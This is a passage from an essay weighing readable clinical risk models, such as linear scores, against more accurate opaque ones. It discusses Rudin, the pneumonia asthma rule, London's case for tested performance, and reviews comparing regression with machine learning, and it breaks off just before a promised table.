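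The rest of Wyatt and Altman's commentary is about evidence, and applies equally to readable and opaque models. They wanted models to be well calibrated, at least as accurate as the doctors who would use them, and tested on new patients at another time and place, with at least five to ten deaths or other outcome events for each input. They also wanted controlled trials of how patients fare when doctors see the predictions, which they thought as necessary for models as for drugs. A readable score that nobody had tested outside its original hospital would fail most of these requirements. They suspected that doctors' reluctance was often "healthy scepticism", but gave no data on whether doctors took up readable models more readily than opaque ones.

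### Rudin's argument

By 2018 a developer could answer the complaint about black boxes by attaching a post-hoc explanation to a neural network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is the wrong remedy. Her examples come from criminal justice and lending as well as medicine, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation can misstate how an opaque model reached its output.
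2. On structured data with meaningful inputs, developers can often build a readable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one.
3. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.
4. For high-stakes decisions, developers should therefore build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that agrees closely may rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs and concluded that it depended on race.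 Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Similarly, if a network relied on kidney function, an explanation built from age might reproduce its outputs quite well, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that age had driven the risk.

This objection is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. Some narrower statements about an opaque model are exactly true. For example, a developer might rerun a network with one patient's blood pressure set to normal and report that the predicted risk falls from 35% to 18%. Rudin separately objects that such statements don't help someone combine the prediction with information the model lacks. She concedes that explanations can help find faults. One neural network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray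 machine. Rudin says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

Rudin's claim about accuracy rests partly on her own projects. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, which used records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and processing the data again. Readability improved accuracy by showing the developers what to fix. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and her team won a prize with an additive one. Neither example is medical, and a credit-scoring result doesn't establish how a neural network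 would perform on intensive-care data.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. Because any dataset is finite, many quite different models may predict almost as well as the best one. She calls these models the Rashomon set. Random forests, neural networks and other methods often get similar scores on the same data, which suggests to her that the set is often large. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin says only that it probably does, and the argument doesn't guarantee an accurate simple model for any particular disease. A developer has to try to build one, and Rudin and Carlson complain that most people who use machine learning never do.

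Trying can be hard work. Rudin treats the search for a readable model as a problem of minimising a total:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms in the model

If λ is 0.01, an extra term is worth including only if it cuts misclassification by at least one percentage point. RiskSLIM, a program Rudin helped develop, applies the same idea to points scores. It searches for the best whole-number weights between −10 and 10, and measures errors as logistic regression does. The usual method is to fit a regression and round its weights, which Rudin says does not tend to give accurate models. That seems too harsh as a general claim, since rounding lowered the AUC of the pelvic-pain score described earlier by only 0.003.

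Rudin also argues that an opaque model makes it hard for people to use what they know about a case. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests, just as a doctor may know that a patient's blood pressure has always been low. Neither can easily tell whether the model has already taken that fact into account, or how far to adjust the risk. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this.

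The other argument is that models with more inputs are more exposed to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five entries. This is a good argument for short models but not for readable weights, because a neural network with five inputs would benefit just as much as a linear one.

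Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". A weaker version of the proposal would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Neither version would require a hospital to accept worse predictions. Rudin writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model, but her proposal would allow one if such a problem arose.

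### The asthma rule

In the best-known medical example, researchers went further than Rudin proposes and gave up accuracy for a model they could read. Their project, based at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s, aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that pneumonia led to more than 900,000 American hospital admissions in 1987 and cost over $3 billion. Treating mild cases at home would save money and be more comfortable for most of those patients.

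The researchers had records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts picked 46 facts about each patient, including age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The researchers trained eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learned rules. They used 9,847 of the patients for training and the other 4,352 for testing.

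*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which produced statements such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program selected the most useful rules and used a weighted vote when they gave conflicting predictions for a patient. The clinicians wanted deaths among patients labelled low risk to stay at about 1%, so the program penalised wrongly labelling a patient low risk much more heavily than the reverse mistake.

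*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned from one dataset that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule looked absurd because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it could have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

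Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the explanation came from the project's doctors. After considering the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern, and that people with asthma may watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. This was an informed guess, but the 2015 account presents it as fact and gives no admission figures to support it.

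The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but the team decided that they were too risky to use on patients. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, and they considered retraining the network without asthma patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or recording every asthma patient in the training data as a death. But they worried about "what other problems might also need fixing". For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody could look inside it to check.

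The team went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive value. Caruana and colleagues wrote their account two decades later, but Cooper and colleagues had already noted in 1997 that a trained network was difficult to inspect, or to modify to include medical knowledge missing from the data.

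In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model, a GAM with added terms for selected pairs of inputs, to the same 14,199 patients. One of its plots showed the asthma pattern, and two others suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either of these two patterns.

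### How much the pneumonia case proves

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, but nobody showed that it had. In 2015 they wrote that if the rule learner had found the pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". By 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure". The inference is reasonable, since the regression had also found the pattern and a network is more flexible than a regression or a rule learner. But the team could have tested it by switching the asthma input from no to yes for the 4,352 test patients and checking whether the predicted risk fell. They describe no such test. Repeating it for all 46 inputs would also have helped them start finding the unknown problems that worried them, though it could miss faults that appear only in certain combinations of inputs.

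The team also learned about the problem from a model it did not go on to use, so a readable model can help to audit a dataset even if the hospital deploys something else. The rule learner was not especially simple. According to Cooper and colleagues, its rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. Working through a whole prediction by hand would have been tedious, but anyone could read a single rule and see that it was odd. On this view, the team could have used the rule learner to look for faults and the repaired network to make predictions.

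Caruana answers that an auditing model reveals only what it happens to learn. The rule learner produced no rules about chest pain, so the researchers did not discover that problem until they had the GAM. This supports their caution about the network, but it also weakens the case for the regression they preferred. Either the regression did not use chest pain and lung disease, or its weights contained the same fault and nobody noticed. Being able to read the weights did not ensure that someone would find every error in them. The project's researchers also still cared about accuracy. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, including Caruana, called for models "with the highest possible level of predictive performance".

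A deeper problem is that the models estimated the wrong probability. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, distinguish a pneumonia patient's chance of surviving with the usual hospital care from her chance of surviving if the doctor sends her home. The hospital needed the second, but the models could estimate only the first because the data covered only people whom doctors had admitted. The two probabilities may be very different for a patient with asthma.

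Ambrosino and colleagues, the original researchers, openly stated their assumption that patients at very low risk in hospital would be at no higher risk at home. They planned to check it against a second study that included people treated at home. The assumption failed for patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues credit the readable model with exposing the failure, but they criticise the 2015 response of patching the asthma weight and any others that looked wrong. The patched model still predicts everyone else's risk in hospital rather than at home.

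Patching also relies on someone noticing a fault, and people mostly notice weights with the wrong sign. Suppose low blood pressure is very dangerous, but hospitals treat it so well that it raises the death rate only a little. Its weight would be far too small for deciding whom to send home, but it would be positive, as any doctor would expect, so nobody reading the table would object. A curve can reveal effects of treatment that a single weight would average over and hide. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes GAMs fitted to the same pneumonia data, in which the risk of death changes abruptly at certain levels of blood urea. Untreated risk would probably rise smoothly, so the breaks suggest that doctors treat patients differently on either side of a threshold.

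Nor do the data say what the corrected weight should be, because they include no patients with asthma whom doctors sent home. Take an invented model that recommends home treatment when the risk of death is below 3%:

| Weight on asthma | Risk for a moderately ill patient with asthma | Risk for a mildly ill patient with asthma |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | 2.2%, send home | 0.7%, send home |
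| 0 | 3.6%, admit | 1.1%, send home |
| +0.5 | 5.7%, admit | 1.8%, send home |
| +1.5 | 14.2%, admit | 4.7%, admit |

Every weight from 0 upwards keeps the moderately ill patient in hospital, but only the largest one admits the mildly ill patient. Someone has to choose the weight using medical judgement. The readable model makes that choice visible, so others can dispute it, but it provides no evidence for any value. Better evidence would have to come from patients treated at home.

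Caruana accepts much of this. He points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the asthma pattern left in, because it correctly predicts who will survive under current treatment, so whether the model is right depends on its use. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he said that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong", by which he meant true in the data but wrong for the intended purpose. He offered no count to support the figure. If he is roughly right, developers have good reason to read a model before they release it, because a high AUC on patients from the same hospitals would not rule out these errors.

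### The benefits claimed for readable weights

Supporters often present interpretability as a single advantage, but they are making at least five separate claims, about different people using the weights at different times:

1. Developers and hospital committees can check a model's plausibility before it affects anyone. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that finding a fault at this stage saves the time and cost of taking a bad model into clinical validation. The asthma rule supports this claim, although post-hoc explanations can also expose some faults.

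2. Doctors can catch wrong predictions. If an unusual combination of inputs has produced a high risk, a doctor who can see the contributions may realise that the model does not suit this patient. Amann and colleagues point out that doctors don't get this from other tests: they know how a laboratory test works in general but cannot explain an individual result. The pneumonia case offers no support here, because the researchers found the fault in a project meeting and not while treating a patient. Caruana said in the interview that many end users never want to look at the model at all. They want a red, yellow or green light, and would ask for more only if the model strongly disagreed with them.

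3. Experts can correct a model by hand. They can change a weight, or redraw a curve in a GAM, without collecting new data or retraining. Caruana advises keeping inputs such as asthma in the model and editing their effects, because deleting them from the data does not solve the problem. Correlated inputs such as wheezing may carry part of the same pattern, which can also complicate an edit.

4. The model behaves predictably. In a plain linear model, a given change in an input moves the log-odds by the same amount for every patient, so nobody will find a small group for whom low blood pressure suddenly counts as a good sign. Developers can build similar guarantees into more complex models. Rudin mentions models that have to give a higher output whenever a chosen input rises. Such a guarantee limits how the output can change, but the risks may still be badly calibrated at another hospital.

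5. Doctors can give patients reasons. Amann and colleagues argue that informed consent requires doctors to explain the core principles and risks of a tool that influences treatment, and that they cannot do this properly for an opaque one. The minimum they ask for is an account of what goes into the model, what comes out and how it learned from examples. A doctor could give that account of a neural network too. With readable weights she can also tell a patient that his smoking added more to his risk than his cholesterol did, though not that giving up would lower it by the same amount.

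## The case for tested performance over readable weights

Most of these benefits depend on someone understanding the model, and critics reply that doctors have long used treatments without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to argue that doctors should judge an opaque model much as they judge a drug, by testing whether it works. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism.

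### London's argument

London thinks people are wrong to expect doctors, and therefore any machine that advises doctors, to explain their decisions the way a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will bear its load. Engineers know nearly all the relevant causes and can calculate from them, but medical knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors often know from experience or a trial that a treatment works long before they know why.

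His next premise is that the explanations doctors do have are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed they were mistaken. Doctors also had a plausible theory for treating advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone-marrow transplant, but the treatment harmed patients without benefiting them. In a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had reason to expect each of them to work.

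Doctors' reasoning can be opaque too. A doctor who decides that a frail patient needs a different dose from the patients in a trial relies on associations she has built up over years and may be unable to list. Another doctor with the same facts might decide differently. Developers can at least run a model on thousands of past cases and count its mistakes.

London concludes that a hospital puts patients' health at risk whenever it chooses the less accurate of two systems. Without concrete assurance of some benefit that makes up for that risk, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes this line and disputes it.

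Suppose that 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients will deteriorate suddenly, and that staff can respond to 1,000 alerts. An opaque model's 1,000 alerts include 400 of the 500, and a linear model's include 350. If the hospital chooses the linear model because its weights are readable, 50 fewer of these patients get an early warning. Those who favour that choice need to show that reading the weights helps at least as many patients.

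London wants more evidence than a high AUC before hospitals trust a model. He wants regulators to approve each model for a named task, as they approve a drug for a named condition, and to discourage other uses. He also wants developers to test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, and to look for the conditions in which it fails. Before routine use, a trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. Wyatt and Altman asked for much the same in 1995, though they also wanted doctors to be able to follow the model.

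London's position is closer to Rudin's than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. Rudin would rule out an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well, and London objects only to giving up accuracy without good reason. Both could accept a points score that matched a neural network. They differ on how often such a match occurs, and they would probably disagree about the pneumonia project, whose team gave up accuracy to get a model it could repair.

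London concludes from that project that a model rating patients with asthma as low-risk is unfit for deciding whom to send home, but that a hospital could still use it to find patients who do badly under standard care and might need more care. He proposes working out which decisions a dataset can support and then testing the model on those decisions. He does not say how the team would have discovered the mismatch between the data and the decision if nobody had read the rule about asthma.

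### Evidence and mechanism

Much of the force of London's argument comes from evidence-based medicine, which asks doctors to rely on the best available clinical studies. Grote describes its ranking of evidence, with expert opinion at the bottom, followed by studies that look back from patients with a disease to their past exposures, studies that follow groups of patients over time, and randomised trials. Laboratory findings about how a drug acts on the body count for little in this ranking because they are only indirect evidence that the drug helps patients.

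A sensible-looking coefficient, such as a positive weight on low blood pressure, gives doctors a reason to expect a risk model to work, just as a plausible theory of tumour growth gives them a reason to expect a drug to work. In both cases, a test on patients is better evidence. On this view, readable weights are valuable only insofar as they improve a model's performance or add to well-founded trust in it.

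Readers can also reject a good model because it looks implausible. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues demonstrated this in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), using simulated patients whose causes of disease they had chosen. Older age made kidney disease more likely, and both made people more likely to be in hospital. The researchers trained their model on 20,000 hospital patients. It performed well on 100,000 new ones, with an AUC of 0.80 and good calibration, yet it treated older age as a sign of lower risk.

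Among those patients, being younger did predict kidney disease, because old people come into hospital for many other reasons. A reviewer who knew that age damages the kidneys might have "corrected" this effect, as Caruana's team corrected the one for asthma, and made the predictions worse. The strongest predictor in the simulation was a prescription for insulin, which does not cause kidney disease but indicated diabetes, which the model had no record of. Carriero and colleagues used an opaque model and SHAP, but they stress that the same problem affects models that are transparent by design, because those also learn associations, not causes.

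The comparison with drugs has two weak points. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that some medical tools, unlike aspirin, require users to understand how they work. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example, because the operator has to know enough about how it works to prevent certain failures. They also argue that developers can provide both testing and explanation, so there is no need to choose between them. That is a fair reply to anyone who opposes readable models in general, but it does not help a hospital that has to choose between a readable model and a more accurate one.

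The argument is also weak because the testing often doesn't happen. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues report that most AI devices had reached the American market by a route that requires makers to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. London could argue, as Babic and colleagues do, that regulators should demand more. Until regulators do, a hospital that gives up readable weights may not get proof of benefit in return.

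### Attacks on post-hoc explanations

Babic and colleagues criticise post-hoc explanation, although people sometimes cite them as critics of interpretability. They explicitly say that their main criticism is not about models whose formula people can follow, such as linear models.

Babic and colleagues' central complaint resembles Rudin's. The reasons an explanation lists may not be the ones that produced the model's output, so a doctor who reads them gains only "ersatz understanding". Two nearly identical patients can also get very different explanations. If something goes wrong, an investigator who relies on the explanation may look in the wrong place. A published regression avoids these problems because the contributions it lists are exact, and they differ little between nearly identical patients.

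People who read explanations tend to fit the reasons into a story, become too confident in it, reason badly with probabilities and defer to machines. A doctor can make all of these mistakes with a linear model's exact coefficients. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that readers can misconstrue even a regression.

They also warn that accuracy would suffer if regulators allowed only models that someone can explain well. The warning mainly concerns images and genetic sequences, which have huge numbers of inputs. They agree with Rudin that complex models may have little advantage on structured data with meaningful inputs, the kind of data behind most clinical risk models in daily use. Their argument about accuracy is therefore a weak objection to a score such as CURB-65.

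Babic and colleagues prefer readable models in one kind of case, even if those models are somewhat less accurate. Their example is a system that predicts the extent of patients' kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They think fairness to the patients who lose out requires a procedure with rules that everyone could see in advance. This reason for readable weights would hold even if no doctor ever caught an error by reading them. For a neural network that recognises more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, by contrast, they think accuracy matters much more than understanding.

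In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam wrote about what they called the false hope of explainable AI. As Cinà and colleagues report their argument, explanation techniques can help users understand how a model behaves in general, but not decide about one patient, because users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for that patient and fall back on intuition.

Cinà and colleagues answer that this is mostly a problem with images. If a program highlights part of a scan, a doctor who sees a kidney there cannot know whether the program responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. In health records, variables such as body mass index and blood glucose have clear meanings, so a doctor can judge whether it makes sense for them to have raised a patient's predicted risk. Linear models have a further advantage, because each variable's contribution to the score is known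 exactly. But a doctor who knows exactly how much glucose added to a patient's score must still judge whether it should have added less in that case, and Ghassemi and colleagues object that such judgement is often poor.

### Accuracy and benefit

Hatherley and colleagues make the most direct reply to London. They argue that a less accurate model may do more good if doctors understand it and use it well, because a prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it.

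Suppose staff at the invented hospital act on 90% of the linear model's correct alerts, so that 315 of the 350 patients it identified get early treatment. The opaque model identified 400, but it would lose its advantage if its opacity led staff to act on fewer than about 79% of its correct alerts, because fewer than 315 patients would then get early treatment.

The weaker version of the claim is that if many doctors will ignore an opaque model, its designers have a reason to build something else, even if the doctors' preference for readable models is only a prejudice. The stronger version is that the preference is justified. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it do well. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and users who find the program opaque. They also note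 that doctors want different things from different tools. In one interview study, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas that they would examine anyway, and one of them said that "it doesn't have to be very accurate".

The reply depends on several premises that only evidence can settle:

- Clinicians use opaque models less than readable ones that perform about as well.
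- They do so because of the opacity, and not because of false alarms, poor design or the lack of an endorsement.
- Seeing the weights leads them to accept more of the correct predictions without also accepting more of the wrong ones.
- The gain from better use is larger than the loss from lower accuracy.

The evidence above supports these premises unevenly. Physicians say they prefer explained outputs, but the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed had come to trust an opaque sepsis system through experience and endorsement. General practitioners use QRISK3 without seeing its weights. If training and a guideline can overcome the aversion to opaque models, a hospital may not have to give up accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention that members of the public who discussed the question in two citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health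 care than in other fields.

In the Copenhagen trial, a detector that outperformed the dispatchers brought no significant improvement when they used it, which supports the first half of the reply. The trial also raises a difficulty for London. Amann and colleagues point out that a trial of an opaque system needs users who trust it before anyone has proved that it works. If those users ignore the system, the trial fails and never produces the evidence that might have persuaded them. A drug trial has less of this problem, because a patient who takes the pill gets its effects whatever the doctor thinks of it.

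Amann and colleagues add that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey it or ignore it. Since the system detects more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, patients might be better off if dispatchers had no say. Supporters of explanation therefore want to give dispatchers the reasons for an alert. Someone who cared only about tested performance could instead argue for automating the decision, although nobody would then filter out the system's many false alarms.

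Even so, Hatherley and colleagues are a little unfair to London when they suggest that he assumes accuracy leads to better health. He asks for trials that compare systems with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and Grote praises him for it. The Copenhagen system had not met that standard. Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban opaque models, and both sides oppose a blanket rule. A trial comparing a readable model with a more accurate opaque one, each used by ordinary clinicians, would satisfy both.

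### Patients outside the test

Another objection is that a test measures a model's performance only on patients like those tested. Grote argues that this matters more for a model than for a drug. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups, doctors often assume that the drug will work about as well elsewhere. But a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because staff there label records differently or use a different camera. He gives the example of a program that, during development, detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

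London's list of tests provides part of the answer. He asks for varied datasets, deliberate attempts to find where a model fails, and continued checks after release. For the Copenhagen system, Amann and colleagues describe two such safeguards, neither of which requires anyone to understand how the system works. Its developers would have to show that it works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, including those of minorities. Failing that, the system should at least detect speech it cannot process reliably, warn the dispatcher and make no prediction.

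Readable weights are also a poor substitute for such tests. Grote, who favours interpretable models, says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work on new patients. A coefficient of 0.9 for low blood pressure looks the same even if a new hospital measures blood pressure differently, so the doctor has to learn about the difference elsewhere. She can at least see from the weights that the model relies on blood pressure, so she knows to ask how the hospital measures it.

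Grote doubts, though, that testing can cover every gap. Privacy rules limit how much medical data developers can pool, and a large model has too many possible shortcuts for them to remove all of them. Good average performance can also hide poor predictions for particular patients, in linear models as well. He prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs consistently across settings to one that does brilliantly in some conditions but can fail badly in others. But he concedes that a regression or decision tree is unlikely to match a neural network that performs astonishingly well at a clinical task. He has more hope for neural networks with some readable parts.

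### Weights for developers and auditors

Some of these arguments suggest a compromise, in which readable weights are useful mainly to the people who build and check a model, and much less so to a doctor treating a patient. Ghassemi and colleagues come close to this view, accepting explanations of a model's general behaviour but not of single predictions. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers may use even rough explanations to generate ideas for improving a system, provided they then test those ideas.

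Developers and auditors have more time than a doctor at the bedside, and they have the original data, so they can investigate a strange weight by examining the patients who account for it. If they misjudge it, they have wasted an afternoon. A doctor who wrongly overrides a prediction may harm her patient, and she may never learn that she was wrong because she has only one patient to go on.

Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive, that many include patients unlike those in ordinary practice, and that most new drugs fail in them, which is a reason to weed out implausible models first. Developers can also use what they learn about a model's inputs to decide which characteristics to balance between the groups in a trial. The asthma rule is a stronger reason to examine models before a trial, because a trial of home treatment might have exposed the fault in the pneumonia model,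 but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home.

In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, the surprising effect of age was correct for hospital patients, so an auditor who finds a weight with an unexpected sign should investigate it before changing it. Investigating takes data and statistical skill, which is another reason to leave the job to specialists.

Under the compromise, hospitals would require developers to make a model's weights available to independent experts, but not to show them on the doctor's screen. QRISK3 already works roughly like this. The compromise also weakens the case for using a linear model at the bedside, because developers could keep a readable model for auditing and deploy a more accurate opaque one, if they accept Caruana's warning that the audit will miss some faults.

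Cinà and colleagues, however, think that clinicians who see the reasons for each prediction can notice and report faults that the developers missed, especially once a model is in use. Doctors could then help audit the model, but only if they look at the reasons and can recognise a bad one.

### The disputed questions of fact

Much of the disagreement is about questions that researchers can answer with data. The first question in the table below matters most to London, because he would have no objection to choosing a linear model that is just as accurate as an opaque one. If the linear model is much less accurate, its supporters need good answers to several of the other questions.

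| Question | Answer that favours tested performance alone | Answer that favours readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| How much accuracy does a linear model lose on the same patients? | Enough to change many decisions | Little or none |
| Do readers understand what a coefficient means? | They take associations for causes, or reject effects that are correct | They draw sound conclusions from it |
| Do developers and auditors find faults by reading weights? | Testing would have found the same faults | They find faults that ordinary tests miss |
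| Do clinicians catch more wrong predictions when they can see the weights? | No, or they reject as many correct ones | Yes, without losing correct ones |
| Why do clinicians ignore accurate opaque models? | False alarms, poor design or lack of endorsement | They cannot see the reasons |
| Do simple models hold up better in new hospitals and over time? | They fail about as often | They fail less often, or in ways that are easier to spot |

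## How much accuracy a linear model gives up

Reports on the pneumonia project differ widely on how much accuracy a linear model gives up. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues reported that their eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues, looking back on the project, gave an AUC of 0.86 for the neural networks and 0.77 for regression. The two reports can both be true because they use different measures and different data.

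### The pneumonia figures

The 1997 measure suited the decision about which patients to treat at home. For most methods, the researchers ranked the 4,352 test patients from safest to sickest, labelled the safest 10%, 20% and so on up to 60% as survivors, and counted how many of them had died. With 30% labelled as survivors, or about 1,300 patients, the error rates were all below 1.5%, or about 20 deaths. Models have little room to differ on this measure because only 11% of the patients died, so even random labelling would give an error rate of about 11%. The measure also leaves out how a model ranks patients within the sickest 40%, whereas the AUC includes the ranking of all patients.

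The test was too small to distinguish between the models. Cooper and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference between regression and another method would take at least 27,000 patients, and more than 2 million for some comparisons.

The wide margin came from a different pneumonia dataset. On the 14,199 patients in the 1997 study, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than the regression's. Experts had already supplied some of the structure that a network would otherwise have to learn from those data. They chose 46 inputs from more than 250 and divided measurements such as blood pressure into clinically meaningful ranges, so that the regression could give each range its own weight. The regression also had nine terms for combinations of inputs, such as age with cancer. Its developers had screened the inputs on all the patients, including those in the test set, which may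 have given the regression a slight advantage.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted newer methods to the same patients, and to a much larger set of records for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They report these AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
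| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs of inputs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On the pneumonia data, the most accurate model in the table is readable. On readmission, regression trails boosted trees by 0.031, but a plain GAM trails them by only 0.004. Most of regression's gap there therefore comes from fitting straight lines, not from being readable. However, a GAM with thousands of inputs has more curves than anyone is likely to study.

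### From AUC to patients

Converting an AUC gap into patients makes it easier to judge. Take 1,000 pneumonia patients with the death rate in these data, so that about 109 die and 891 survive. Set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of the survivors, or 178 people. Suppose also that risk scores follow bell curves of equal width among those who die and those who survive. The AUC then determines the distance d between the two curves, in standard deviations, and d determines how many deaths the model flags:

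AUC = Φ(d / √2)

share of deaths flagged = Φ(d − 0.84)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 0.84 is the point that 20% of survivors exceed.

| AUCs compared | Deaths flagged at the lower AUC | Deaths flagged at the higher AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.843 and 0.858 | 78 | 81 | 3 |
| 0.77 and 0.86 | 63 | 82 | 19 |

These figures are rough, because real scores rarely follow perfect bell curves and the second row uses the death rate from the first dataset. Still, the size of the gap matters. A hospital might reasonably accept three fewer correct flags per thousand patients in exchange for a model it can inspect and repair, but it would need a much stronger reason to accept 19 fewer.

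### The 2019 review

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that tried both logistic regression and machine learning on the same clinical problem. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 inputs. Most studies tried several models, which gave 282 comparisons of AUC.

The reviewers rated 145 of these comparisons as having a low risk of bias, which meant, for example, that both methods had the same candidate inputs and the developers had tested them properly. In those, regression and machine learning performed equally well on average. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the log-odds scale that the reviewers used for AUCs, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Machine learning's advantage therefore appeared only where the comparison was unfair or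 poorly described. A common fault was to choose a model's inputs or settings using all the data, including the test patients, which tends to inflate the results of flexible methods most.

The review's title claims slightly more than its evidence supports. The 95% confidence interval for the fair comparisons ran from −0.18 to 0.18. If regression has an AUC of 0.75, that interval is consistent with an average AUC for machine learning of 0.71 to 0.78. The review therefore cannot rule out an average gain of 0.03, which would be worth having for some decisions.

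The review also excluded studies that used images, signals or very large numbers of measurements per patient. Only three of the 26 studies with neural networks clearly used more than one hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about deep learning. In the seven studies with more than 100 inputs, where machine learning supposedly does best, the median difference was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression, but all of those comparisons had a high risk of bias.

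Hu (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, objects that the review by Christodoulou and colleagues compared only AUCs and did not examine whether sample size or the choice of settings explained the results. They acknowledged the second point. But the studies did not always test regression fairly either. Only seven of the 71 clearly checked whether a curve would fit a measurement better than a straight line, a routine step in building a good regression.

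### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent reviews cover single conditions. The table gives average AUCs from *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction*, *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension*, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* and *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*. The last review covers stroke patients who do not recover even though doctors reopen the blocked artery.

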